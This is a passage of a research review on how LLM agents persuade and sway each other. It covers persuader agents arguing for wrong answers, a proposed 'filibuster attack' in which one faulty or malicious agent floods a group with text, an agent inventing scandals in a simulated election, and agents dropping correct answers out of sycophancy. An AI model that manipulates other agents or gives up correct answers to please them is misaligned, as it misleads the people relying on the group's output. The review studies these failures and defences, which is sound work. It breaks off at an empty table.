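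One more plain statement of the answer had a large effect on persuasion, but repeating it had no further effect, which differs from what the paper's summary suggests. Twenty tokens of the repeated conclusion, about a sentence, worked as well as several hundred tokens of padding. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed total of 362 tokens, in which the conclusion appeared between one and ten times and padding filled the rest. The persuasion rate was 73–74% with one appearance and within about a point of that with ten. It made little difference whether the conclusion came at the start, in the middle or at the end. The rising numbers in the bottom row of the table are therefore probably due to length.

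The reason length has this effect is less clear. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to length bias, a tendency of models to rate longer texts as better. But the filler's position could also matter. It replaces the reasoning that normally comes before a model's reply, so it would separate the question from the argument by hundreds of tokens, and the persuadee would read the case for the wrong answer just before responding. Position can have a large effect. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0–17% when it spoke first, the opposite of the first-speaker advantage in the debates described earlier. Filler may also disrupt models because they rarely see padding in the middle of a text. Adding the same filler to a message that doesn't argue for anything would test this. If the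 persuadee still lost correct answers, the filler would be confusing it rather than persuading it.

Long arguments are also hard to resist in experiments with ordinary prose. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) varied the length of misleading arguments from one sentence to three paragraphs. Agents performed worse as the arguments they read got longer, though how much worse depended on the task. However, three paragraphs can contain more reasons than one sentence, so this isolates the effect of length less well than adding padding to an argument does.

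Outside such experiments, longer arguments may often be better. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. Qwen3 was more persuasive, and in the unresolved debates that the researchers read closely, it wrote more, responded more directly to its opponent, and was more negative in tone. But Qwen3 had also been more accurate before the debate, and when the models disagreed at first, debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong. *Reasoning or Rambling?* could not have found such a benefit, because its persuaders always argued for wrong answers to the exam questions.

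Repetition over several turns may also have a different effect from repetition within one message. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o by repeating the same scripted objection ten times after it had made a correct medical decision. Plain disagreement made it change its decision in 22.7% of cases, but it usually changed back after about one turn. When the objection named a particular wrong answer, GPT-4o gave in less often but tended to stay with the new answer. Its final accuracy in that condition was 84.1%, the lowest in the test. The first change typically came around the fourth to sixth turn, although GPT-4o had received no new information by then. The test covered one model facing scripted objections, so agents that respond to each other may behave differently.

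Zhao and colleagues warn of a "filibuster attack", in which one malicious or faulty agent wins over a group by flooding it with text. They didn't test the attack, but their results make it plausible for small models.

### Does it matter that the right answer is always A?

In all the exam questions, the correct answer was option A and the persuader argued for option D. Many language models favour certain letters in multiple-choice tests, so keeping these positions fixed could distort the results. A model that favours D will seem easy to persuade, while one that favours A will get some questions right by luck, and these will count as correct answers for the persuader to overturn.

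Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a reverse test, from D to A. They found the same pattern across models but different persuasion rates, and they don't say how much the rates changed. The 46.3% in the first table is therefore a poor estimate of how often Qwen2.5-7B would be persuaded if the options were in random order.

Comparisons between conditions are safer, since the letters were the same in all of them. But the bias could still affect the filler results. If filler confuses a model, it may default to the letter it picks most often, and if that letter is D, the measured persuasion rate rises even though the model hasn't been persuaded. The reverse test reduces this concern for differences between models, but Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the filler experiment with the letters swapped. Shuffling the options separately for each question would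 remove the problem.

### What the persuadee reads most closely

Zhao and colleagues used attention weights to see which parts of an argument affect the persuadee. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In an example from Qwen2.5-7B, each token of the persuader's conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. They conclude that the model responds to confident phrases such as "makes perfect sense" rather than to the reasons.

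These are averages per token, and explanations are long. At those rates, a conclusion of 10 tokens would get 6.3% of the attention and an explanation of 300 tokens would get 9%, so the model may not be neglecting the explanation as a whole. In another test, Zhao and colleagues hid the tokens that expressed the conclusion but left the reasoning visible, and a model that had given in before no longer did so. This would be expected if the hidden tokens included the letter D, because a persuadee can hardly adopt an answer it can't see. They make the same point in their limitations and describe these analyses as diagnostic rather than as proof of a mechanism.

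The analysis led to a defensive prompt that instructs the persuadee to identify anything misleading, incorrect or irrelevant in the other participant's message, explain why this shouldn't affect its reasoning, and then choose an answer based on facts and its own knowledge. With Llama-3-8B as the persuader, the prompt lowered the persuasion rate and raised the remain rate in several models.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, under the ordinary prompt the persuadee must reply with a single letter and no explanation, while under the defensive prompt it can write out its reasoning first. Since reasoning already helps models resist, some of the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the warning. Testing a prompt that asks for reasoning without mentioning misleading statements would show how much the warning adds. Second, the persuaders were always wrong, so an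 agent that ignored every message would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues concede that their prompt may prevent useful changes of mind as well as harmful ones. In a debate like those in *CRAwDAD*, where most changes were corrections, such a prompt could make the answers worse.

Agents in ordinary debates may also need less protection than these persuasion rates suggest. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of cases. Ordering one side to oppose the other's message produced stronger language but rarely a new position. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, endorsed its earlier position less strongly after a forced objection, but the probability it gave to its chosen option fell by only 2.5 points. These models were newer, each debate had a record of what its members had said before, and nobody had told them to defend an answer known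 to be false. Any of these differences could explain why they changed their positions so little.

### Passing an argument along

An agent that has changed its answer may then persuade others. Zhao and colleagues tested this in chains, where agent A argues with B, and B then argues with C for the answer it now holds. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B directly in 54.2% of cases, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B was the intermediary. Some loss is expected because persuasion can fail at either step. If each step succeeds half the time, the chain succeeds a quarter of the time.

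Cases in which a chain outperforms direct persuasion are more surprising. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest ones with Llama-3-8B as the first persuader and DeepSeek-R1 as the final target:

| Agents between the first and the last | Subjective questions | Objective questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| One | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Two | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| Two, in the other order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
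| Three | 21.2% | 5.7% |

On subjective questions, adding two intermediate agents between Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 nearly tripled the persuasion rate. The paper's explanation is that an intermediate agent restates the argument in a style that suits the target better. But Llama-3-8B was bad at persuading DeepSeek-R1 directly, and the model that replaced it in the last step may have been more persuasive. Swapping the two intermediate agents put a different model last and lowered the rate from 31.7% to 22.2%, which fits this second explanation. Having each intermediate agent argue with DeepSeek-R1 on its own, and comparing those rates with the chain's, would separate the two effects.

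### Persuaders in a small social network

In a network, an agent hears from several others at once and chooses what to pass on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates this using the follower connections from five real Twitter networks, each with 18 to 42 accounts. Each account becomes an agent that can post, comment, like, repost or follow others. All the agents in a run use the same model (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro).

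Each run is about one of 55 policy statements, such as a ban on new petrol cars by 2035. In one version, a single persuader argues for the statement, and the other version adds a second persuader that argues against it. The remaining agents are not told to persuade anyone. With two random repetitions of each combination, there are 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

After every round, the program measures each agent's stance. It asks the agent to choose among seven options from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (6), but instead of taking the chosen option, it reads the probability p that the model gives to each one:

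b = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 6·p₆) / 6

A score of 0 means certain disagreement and 1 means certain agreement. For example, if a model gives 50% probability each to "neutral" (3) and "lean to agree" (4), the score is 3.5 / 6, or about 0.58. This lets the researchers detect shifts too small to change the model's answer.

With one persuader, most agents moved towards its position. On GPT-4o, 53.4% of agents had stances that rose by at least 0.10 and ended up in favour. When an opposing persuader was added, average stances ended close to the model's stance on the same statement outside the network, but individual agents swung back and forth on the way. On GPT-4o, 57.8% of agents started near neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times as many as with one persuader.

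### Persuaders and go-betweens

Agents could read a persuader's post directly, or get the same position second-hand when another agent reposted, quoted or reframed it. To compare the two routes, the researchers counted how often each agent encountered each of them in a round and fitted an equation for the change in its stance:

Δb = α + Σ β_c · x_c + ε

Here x_c is the number of posts that arrived by route c, β_c is the average change in stance associated with one more such post, α is the change with no such posts, and ε is the part of the change the equation doesn't explain.

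When two persuaders competed, each direct post in favour of the statement was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, depending on the model, and each direct post against it with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Agents read roughly 50 direct posts from each side, so these changes add up to between 0.16 and 0.32 over a run. Relayed posts had a much smaller total effect, between 0.015 and 0.053 for the opposing side and close to zero for the supporting side. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model on which a relayed post against the statement had about as much effect as a direct one.

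The evidence about direct posts is fairly solid. Their effects had the same sign on every model and topic, and persisted after controlling for the agent, the round, the network and the agent's previous stance. The effect of relays was less robust. It lost statistical significance after controlling for network and topic, and regained it only when the previous stance was also included. Posts were not assigned to agents at random, so an agent already drifting towards one side may have followed more accounts on that side and seen more of its posts. Most of the measured influence came directly from the persuaders, although the paper's title emphasizes cascades.

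With a single persuader, neither route had a consistent effect, which is odd because these were the runs in which most agents moved towards the persuader. The prompts may partly explain this. Each agent's prompt includes a sentence describing its stance, and in the single-persuader version none of the possible sentences expressed disagreement. An agent with a score of 0.5, which is neutral on the probe, would read that it "somewhat agrees". If the program updates this sentence after each measurement, as the paper suggests, an agent could drift towards agreement without reading anything persuasive. The study didn't include a network without a persuader, which would reveal this drift.

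A small side experiment gives better evidence that the persuaders' words mattered. The researchers reversed the persuader's starting claim on four topics and kept everything else the same. With two persuaders, the agents' movement reversed direction on both models tested. With one persuader, it reversed for GPT-4.1, from an average of +0.049 to −0.107, but only shrank for GPT-4o, from +0.056 to +0.008. This test had only 32 runs, with four persuadees in each network.

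The researchers also report that dense connections weaken a lone persuader. In the network where agents had the most connections, 22–52% of them moved towards the persuader, compared with 69–83% in the other four networks. The researchers suggest that the agents' messages to each other drowned out the persuader's. But starting stances depended on how close an agent was to the persuader, so nearly everyone in the dense network started out agreeing with it and had little room to move further. With two persuaders, the starting stances were balanced and the pattern reversed, with 49–68% of agents in the dense network moving towards the first persuader, compared with 37–55% in the others. Limited room to move can't explain that reversal, but there was only one dense network, so something else about it might.

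### What agents write and where they stand

Most of the shifts in the agents' views in these networks did not show in their messages. The probe recorded large shifts in many agents over the ten rounds, but only 0.18% of the persuadees' messages showed an outright reversal. Some softening appeared in 12.4%, and a hardening of views in 0.11%.

The persuaders' plans were also an unreliable guide to their messages. Each persuader wrote down its strategy before acting, and GPT-5-mini labelled the plan and the resulting message for six classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or to other people's opinions (social proof). Only 72.7% of the planned techniques appeared in the message. Social proof appeared in 84.8% of plans but only 49.6% of messages. Two people checked 50 messages and judged 87.3% of the labels correct, but they could see GPT-5-mini's labels before deciding, which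 may have made them more lenient.

The study also reports that by the second or third round, 94.0% of the persuadees' messages shared a technique with an earlier message from a persuader. Even without imitation, a lot of overlap would arise by chance, because there are only six broad categories of technique and one of them, appeals to commitment, appears in three quarters of the persuaders' messages.

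The importance of the gap between words and stance depends on what the probe measures. The agents answer the probe with their feed of recent posts in view, so a higher score may mean only that those posts make agreement a more likely continuation of the text. Researchers could test whether the shift lasts by asking the agents again without the feed, or by giving them a decision that depends on their view. *Belief Cascades* describes its scores as elicited stances rather than beliefs. Developers mainly need to know whether those scores predict what an agent does next.

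### An election among sixteen voters

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election on a copy of Twitter, with two candidates, 16 voters and an extra agent that made up news, including scandals about whoever was leading. The voters ran on eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2, and had randomly generated political views and personalities. Over 11 simulations, they produced 43,037 posts and comments.

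A language model then labelled each message with whichever of 25 persuasion techniques it contained. It found 125,254 instances, nearly three per message. Appeals to credibility were the most common, with 18,126, followed by appeals to logic and emotion, vagueness and distraction. The agents were not instructed to use these techniques. But no human checked the labels, and the model may have applied them too readily, since each message had at most 280 characters.

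The 280-character limit also ruled out writing more, which was the most effective tactic in *Reasoning or Rambling?*. In one group of simulations, "information overload" was the only technique on the list that never appeared.

The labels record which techniques agents used, but the study didn't test whether any technique won votes. In one set of simulations, candidates running on Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of their elections, and those running on Claude 3.5 Haiku lost all four of theirs. In another set, which varied only the random seed, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini each won two elections, lost two and tied two. Bao notes that the sample is too small to tell skill from luck.

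In one strange episode, agents started asking candidates for "ink", by which they apparently meant signed, written policy commitments. The demand, with the slogan "no ink, no vote", spread until most messages were about it. One agent claimed the ink existed and cited a time on the second day, while another dismissed it because it had no document numbers. The candidates could only post, reply, like and vote, so they could not produce a signed document. The agents' insistence on evidence had become a slogan they repeated to one another, though no persuader had set out to spread it.

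## Why do groups of agents agree on wrong answers?

The persuaders in those experiments had instructions to win others over, but groups also settle on wrong answers in ordinary debates, where every agent's task is to find the right one. Sometimes this happens after one member has already solved the problem.

### How a right answer disappears

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of agents on problems like this one. One party venue charges a flat $200 plus $5 per guest for food. Another charges $25 per guest with food included. For how many guests do they cost the same? The answer is 10, since 200 + 5 × 10 = 25 × 10. An agent that leaves out the $5 food charge divides 200 by 25 and gets 8.

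Suppose three agents debate this problem over two rounds. The first agent starts with the correct answer, 10, and the other two start with 8. In the first round, each agent reads the others' solutions alongside its own, and the first agent changes its answer to 8. In the second round, the agents read only the first-round solutions, which all arrive at 8. The correct solution is no longer in any agent's prompt, so it can return only if an agent works it out again.

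A vote before this debate would also have produced 8, so the discussion failed to improve the group's answer but didn't make it worse. A debate can do more damage if it starts with two agents on 10 and one on 8, because the majority becomes wrong if one agent switches to 8. Conformity can explain only the first case, because agents that follow the majority give up a correct minority answer but don't change the majority's. So if a group scores lower after discussion than a vote on its members' first answers would have, some agents must have done something other than follow the majority.

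The first agent may have switched because two others agreed (conformity). If so, sending it the bare answer "8" twice, without any reasoning, should have the same effect. It may instead have switched to avoid disagreeing (sycophancy). In that case, one peer might be enough, and an instruction to be more independent should help. The wrong solution may also have convinced it. Or it may have changed its answer because the program asked again, in which case it might have done so with no peers.

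If the other two agents run on the same model, they may both have forgotten the food for the same reason, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than it looks. Qian describes an experiment by Hao and colleagues that separates some of these causes by having agents reconsider alone, see only their peers' positions, or read their peers' full reasoning.

### Before and after the conversation

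Wynn and colleagues tested all ten possible groups of three agents using GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The groups answered multiple-choice questions on common sense (CommonSenseQA) and academic subjects (MMLU), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers used 100 questions per task and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after two rounds of debate for six of the groups.

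| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
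| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across the ten groups and three tasks, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons and rose in nine. It fell in every group on CommonSenseQA. Many of the changes are smaller than the margins of error, including all three for GPT-4o-mini on its own, but the larger falls in the groups of Llama and Mistral are hard to explain by chance.

Majority-following alone can't explain these falls. Wynn and colleagues report that agents often switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and favoured agreement over challenging a flawed argument. Their debate prompt may have encouraged this, since they used it to present the other solutions as "additional advice" and ask for an updated answer. Comparing votes before and after a debate also can't show how many agents would have changed their answers without reading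 their peers' solutions.

### The best member loses the vote

A group can improve through debate and still do worse than its strongest member would alone. Qian cites a paper on this problem, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), and the figures from Wynn and colleagues contain many examples. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU. After debate, a group of GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents scored 68.0%, and a group of GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral scored 63.4%. Of the 15 results for mixed groups that included GPT-4o-mini, 14 were lower than the score it got alone, a few only slightly.

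Most of this loss came from giving every agent an equal vote. The group with two Llama agents was already down to 65.0% on MMLU before the agents had read each other's answers. Debate recovered three points, far too little to make up for letting two weaker models outvote a stronger one. To avoid this, the agents would have to recognise which of them is the expert, and the prompt didn't identify it.

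### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, set out to measure sycophancy between agents. They look at debates that begin in disagreement with at least one agent right, and calculate a disagreement collapse rate:

DCR = (those that don't end with every agent right) / (all debates that begin this way)

For example, suppose 100 debates begin with a disagreement and at least one correct agent. If 60 end with all agents right, 15 with all agents wrong and 25 still in disagreement, the rate is 40%.

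The name is misleading in some of these cases. When agents debate without a judge, the rate counts a correct agent that holds out to the end as a collapse, although holding out is the opposite of sycophancy. It also counts a group of three that ends with two agents right and one wrong, even though a majority vote would be correct.

The rate also makes small groups look worse, because when two agents disagree, at most one is right, while in a group of three, two may already be right and have only one left to convince. On CommonSenseQA, the rate was 86.4% for two copies of Llama 3.3-70B and 49.4% for three. Yao and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that adding agents makes a group more resilient to sycophancy.

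They therefore use a second measure, a sycophancy score from 0 to 100, for which GPT-5-mini judges whether an agent's new answer contains independent reasoning or echoes what the others wrote. A third measure, the negative agreement rate, is meant to show how often an agent abandons a correct answer, but its printed formula counts the rounds after which no agent in the group still holds a correct answer.

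To control sycophancy, the researchers wrote eight versions of the system prompt. The first makes the agent a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree, and the eighth makes it a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even when that makes it less accurate. Groups without a judge did worst when every agent was a strong peacemaker and best when they mixed troublemakers and peacemakers. In debates with a judge, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

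Agents predictably do worse when their prompt ranks harmony above accuracy. The advantage of mixed groups is more informative because it means some willingness to yield is useful. In the party problem, the right answer can spread only if the two agents that chose 8 change their answer. Ideally, the troublemaker would be the agent that is right, which fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that stubbornness helps when the stronger agent is the stubborn one. But developers who use debate usually don't know in advance which agent is right.

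### Asking again without any peers

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate these causes. They tested teams of ten identical agents on GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and on five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every agent answered each question three times, and a vote decided the team's final answer.

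In the debate condition, agents saw their own previous answer, along with the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of all nine peers. The prompt included a warning that the peers might be wrong. In the self-correction condition, agents received the same request to reconsider but saw only their own previous answer. In a third condition, agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer without adding information about the question.

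| Task | Model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| | Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| | Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
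| | Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| | Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate never beat self-correction in this table. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled the accuracy of a single attempt, but agents that reconsidered alone gained slightly more. Voting alone can't explain this gain, because in the first round at least one of the ten agents was right on only 39.7% of the problems. Asking again therefore added at least 21 points, and most of the changes it caused must have been improvements.

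Repeating the question also accounts for most of the correct answers that Qwen's agents abandoned on GSM-Hard. From one round to the next, they dropped a correct answer 6.9% of the time in debate, 6.2% when answering alone and 7.1% after reading unrelated text. Without the last two conditions for comparison, peer influence would have seemed to explain all the correct answers dropped in debate.

Ministral behaved very differently on the same problems. In debate, its agents abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers, and the team did worse than a single attempt. Unrelated text lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with self-correction, and relevant text lowered it by another 10.6. More than half of the drop therefore seems to come from simply having other agents' text in the prompt. Conformity explains the rest poorly, since Ministral's agents agreed with each other less after debating than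 after working alone. In 56 of the 100 cases that only self-correction got right, most of the debating agents had started with the correct answer.

Correct minorities survived less often in debate than in self-correction for all three models. On GSM-Hard, at least one agent was correct at the end on 64.5% of problems in debate and 70.3% in self-correction for Qwen, 48.7% and 54.7% for Llama, and 53.0% and 67.0% for Ministral. This measure is less useful for multiple-choice questions, because when ten agents scatter their answers over four options, at least one will often be right by luck.

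### How solid are these results?

Bertalanič and Fortuna emphasise "modal sycophancy", which their main text defines as abandoning one's own reasoning to adopt the most common peer answer. The rate reached 85.5%. But their appendix tables count every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including agents that held it from the beginning, so the rate mostly measures how much the agents agree. In a test with a reasoning model, it was 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of agents changed their answer.

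The change in agreement is better evidence of conformity. On GSM-Hard, the share of Qwen agents giving their team's most common answer started at 58.4%. It rose to 73.0% when agents corrected their own answers alone and to 83.5% when they debated. More than half of the rise under debate also occurred without contact between agents, so conformity can account for at most the remaining ten points. For Llama, final agreement was 21 points higher after debate than after self-correction.

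Some of the accuracy gaps are better supported than others. Ministral's 27.6-point loss on GSM-Hard is far too large to be chance. Its 3.3-point loss on MMLU-Hard is a difference of ten answers out of 300, since the team answered 100 questions three times each. The paper reports a p-value of 0.002 for this smaller gap, which would be possible only if debate never solved a question that self-correction missed.

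Qwen's six-point loss on MMLU-Hard disappeared when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. Debate then scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%. Debate was not always worse for these small models, but the main experiments provide no evidence that it was worth the extra computation.

Debate used 2.2–3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction. Nearly all the increase came from reading, as it did in Mangold's long debates. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem and read 15,800 in debate, compared with 2,300 and 3,100 in self-correction. Letting each agent read output from only two peers cut the total from 18,240 to 8,251 tokens and didn't lower accuracy.

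Self-correction by a team also uses many tokens, because ten agents each write three answers. The researchers tested a single agent too, giving it ten times the usual output limit and telling it to check its work. With Qwen, this agent scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens. That matched the self-correcting team's score and was six points higher than debate, which used 17,401 tokens. But on GSM-Hard the single agent scored only 43.5%, well below both the self-correcting and debating teams.

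### Ten copies of one model

On MMLU-Hard, most of the agreement existed before the debate. In the first round, before Qwen's ten agents had read anything from each other, an average of 87.2% of them gave the same answer, though a single agent was right only 57.3% of the time. Debate raised the agreement to 90.1%. A team like this agrees on wrong answers mainly because its members make the same mistakes.

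Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for how much such overlap weakens a vote. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, the group offers roughly the protection of a smaller number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective group size is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. At 0.9 it is 1.1, so the other nine agents add almost nothing. Debate tends to raise the correlation because agents read increasingly similar text. The formula comes from an upper limit on how often the vote can be wrong, so a smaller effective group has a weaker guarantee of accuracy but doesn't necessarily make more mistakes.

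Mixing models is the obvious remedy, but a small test by Bertalanič and Fortuna gave conflicting results. After debate, a team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard, while the two single-model teams scored 39.3% and 20.7%. On MMLU-Hard, the mixed team did worse than the all-Ministral team.

A mixed team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone. Self-correction fell just as far, so the conversation wasn't responsible for the drop. Something else may have differed in that test. At the start, at least one of the mixed team's ten members had the correct answer on only 19.3% of problems, less than half the share for teams made up of just one of the models. Each mixture answered only 100 questions per task.

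### Plenty of disagreement, few new answers

Qian's committees of newer models behaved quite differently. They debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys, and members kept their original option in over 90% of cases. The tone instruction still strongly affected how much they said they agreed with the message they were answering. Depending on the committee, members reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under the friendly instruction and 9.5–19.3% under the hostile one.

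"Hostile" in this study means rigorous rather than insulting. A member must test its own position as well as others', make the best case for an opposing view before attacking it, and agree only when convinced. This resembles good refereeing more than the sarcasm and contempt in Mangold's debates.

Agents can argue without changing their answers. In one exchange, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Thinking Machines' Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Under the hostile instruction, Terra still attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections, but neither model changed its answer.

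Under the hostile instruction, pairs of identical models mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement, and they reported qualified disagreement in 12.0% of replies. Pairs of models from different developers reported qualified disagreement in 43.7% of replies, but their members did not change their options any more often.

The figure of over 90% probably overstates how firmly members held their positions. Even with no tone instruction, 64.7–92.4% of replies reported strong agreement, so many members had no reason to change. The turns after a peer had objected are a fairer test. In the combined rows of Qian's table for two-member debates, members changed their option in about 12% of these turns when the models came from different developers, and in a little over a fifth when they came from the same one. Across all turns, the rate was 4–5%.

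Nearly all of these changes came from members who reported agreeing with the objection. In one case, Terra changed its answer on whether homosexuality is morally acceptable from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" after Inkling pointed out how people would normally understand the question. This was a small change, because the new answer still fitted Terra's original view that homosexuality deserves no condemnation.

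### Why do some agents yield so easily?

The type of question can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that agents gave in more often on opinions than on exam questions, so Qian's agents should have been easier to persuade than those of Wynn and colleagues, not harder. However, exam questions could produce more changes because an agent can find a definite error in its own calculation, which it can rarely do with its answer to a survey question.

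The models probably matter more. Qian used models from 2026 that reason before they answer, whereas Wynn and colleagues used small or older models without a reasoning mode. Bertalanič and Fortuna provide a closer comparison, because they also ran their procedure on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. Only 2.2–6.1% of these agents changed their answer in a given round, compared with 20–70% in the main experiments. But a single Qwen3-8B agent with reasoning got 85% of the MMLU-Hard questions right, so the teams also had fewer disagreements to resolve.

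A model is much less likely to change its answer once it has stated one. Qian measured the probability that two of the models gave to their chosen option. For Qwen3.8-27B, this was 45.9% when the model saw only the question and 93.0% when its context also included its own answer. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. By contrast, the models being persuaded in Zhao and colleagues' study had no record of their earlier answers.

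But the agents in the other two debate studies did see their earlier answers, and many still gave them up. Whether agents keep their answers may depend on whether they also see their earlier reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna's prompt repeated only an agent's last answer, such as a number, while Qian's included a paragraph of the agent's reasons. An experiment could test this by giving one set of recent models exam questions on which they initially disagree, and varying only how much of their own earlier reasoning they see.

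### When talking helps

Liu and colleagues use a simple model of belief, based on work by Choi and colleagues, to explain when a debate should improve answers. Suppose an agent has 10 points of evidence, 6 of them for the correct answer, so it gives that answer with probability 0.6. It reads the answers of two peers, each also right with probability 0.6, and adds a point for each. On average, 1.2 of the 2 new points go to the correct answer, which gives the agent 7.2 points out of 12 and the same 0.6 probability of being right. A particular debate may raise or lower that probability, but on average, counting other agents' answers does not change it.

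The average improves only if agents can tell good solutions from bad ones. Suppose the agent also judges the solutions it reads and adds 2 more points on that basis, with an average of 1.6 going to the correct answer. It then has 8.8 points out of 14, or 0.63. In general,

expected pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + δ / (S + C)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer, S is the number of points before the round (10) and C is the number added during it (4). The critique advantage δ is the number of critique points that go to the correct answer beyond what the agent's existing belief would have given it, which here is 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. If agents prefer confident nonsense, δ is negative and debate makes them less likely to be correct. Because S grows with every round, later rounds change p less, which fits the common finding that debates improve early and then level off or decline.

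Under the model's assumptions, an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself. A strong agent among weak ones instead starts at a disadvantage, which its critique must first overcome.

Some groups seem to have a positive δ. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, the group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K through debate. Teams of Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on rose from 86% to 90% on MMLU-Hard, while self-correction reached 87%. In the first round of that debate, 3.3% of agents went from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. The test had a hundred questions, so the three-point lead over self-correction could be chance.

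Yao and colleagues found larger gains on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two Qwen3-32B agents and one Llama 3.3-70B scored 73.0% without a judge and 74.2% with one, while Qwen alone scored 66.5%. On CommonSenseQA, the same groups gained about a point or less. However, they compared the groups with a single agent rather than a vote.

Training may be able to raise δ directly. Liu and colleagues had three small Qwen models write several solutions to a mathematics problem, then showed them two of those solutions, usually with different answers. The models were rewarded for a correct final answer. Liu and colleagues report that the training improved debates across several set-ups. It also made the models more accurate on their own, so some of the improvement probably came from better first answers.

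## What goes wrong when agents divide up a task?

Agents that write software together each do only part of the job, unlike agents in a debate, any of which could answer the question alone. One agent's mistake becomes the next one's starting point. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists what goes wrong in such groups in its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in March and revised in October of that year.

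### Fourteen kinds of failure

The researchers closely read 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. They started without categories, described the problems they saw, and merged descriptions that matched. Social scientists call this method grounded theory. To test whether the definitions were clear, three people labelled 15 traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.88.

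κ corrects for chance agreement, which matters here because most kinds of failure are rare. Two people who each attach a label to 5% of traces at random agree on 90.5% of traces, nearly always because neither used the label. They would have to agree on about 98.9% to reach a κ of 0.88. But 15 traces is a small sample for 14 types of failure, and the rarest types probably came up once or twice at most.

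OpenAI's o1 then labelled a much larger set of traces, and its agreement with human labels was κ = 0.77. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports more than 1,600 traces in this set, from seven frameworks (software packages for running groups of agents). The tasks included programming, mathematics and general office work. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which newer models have since superseded.

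| Group | Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
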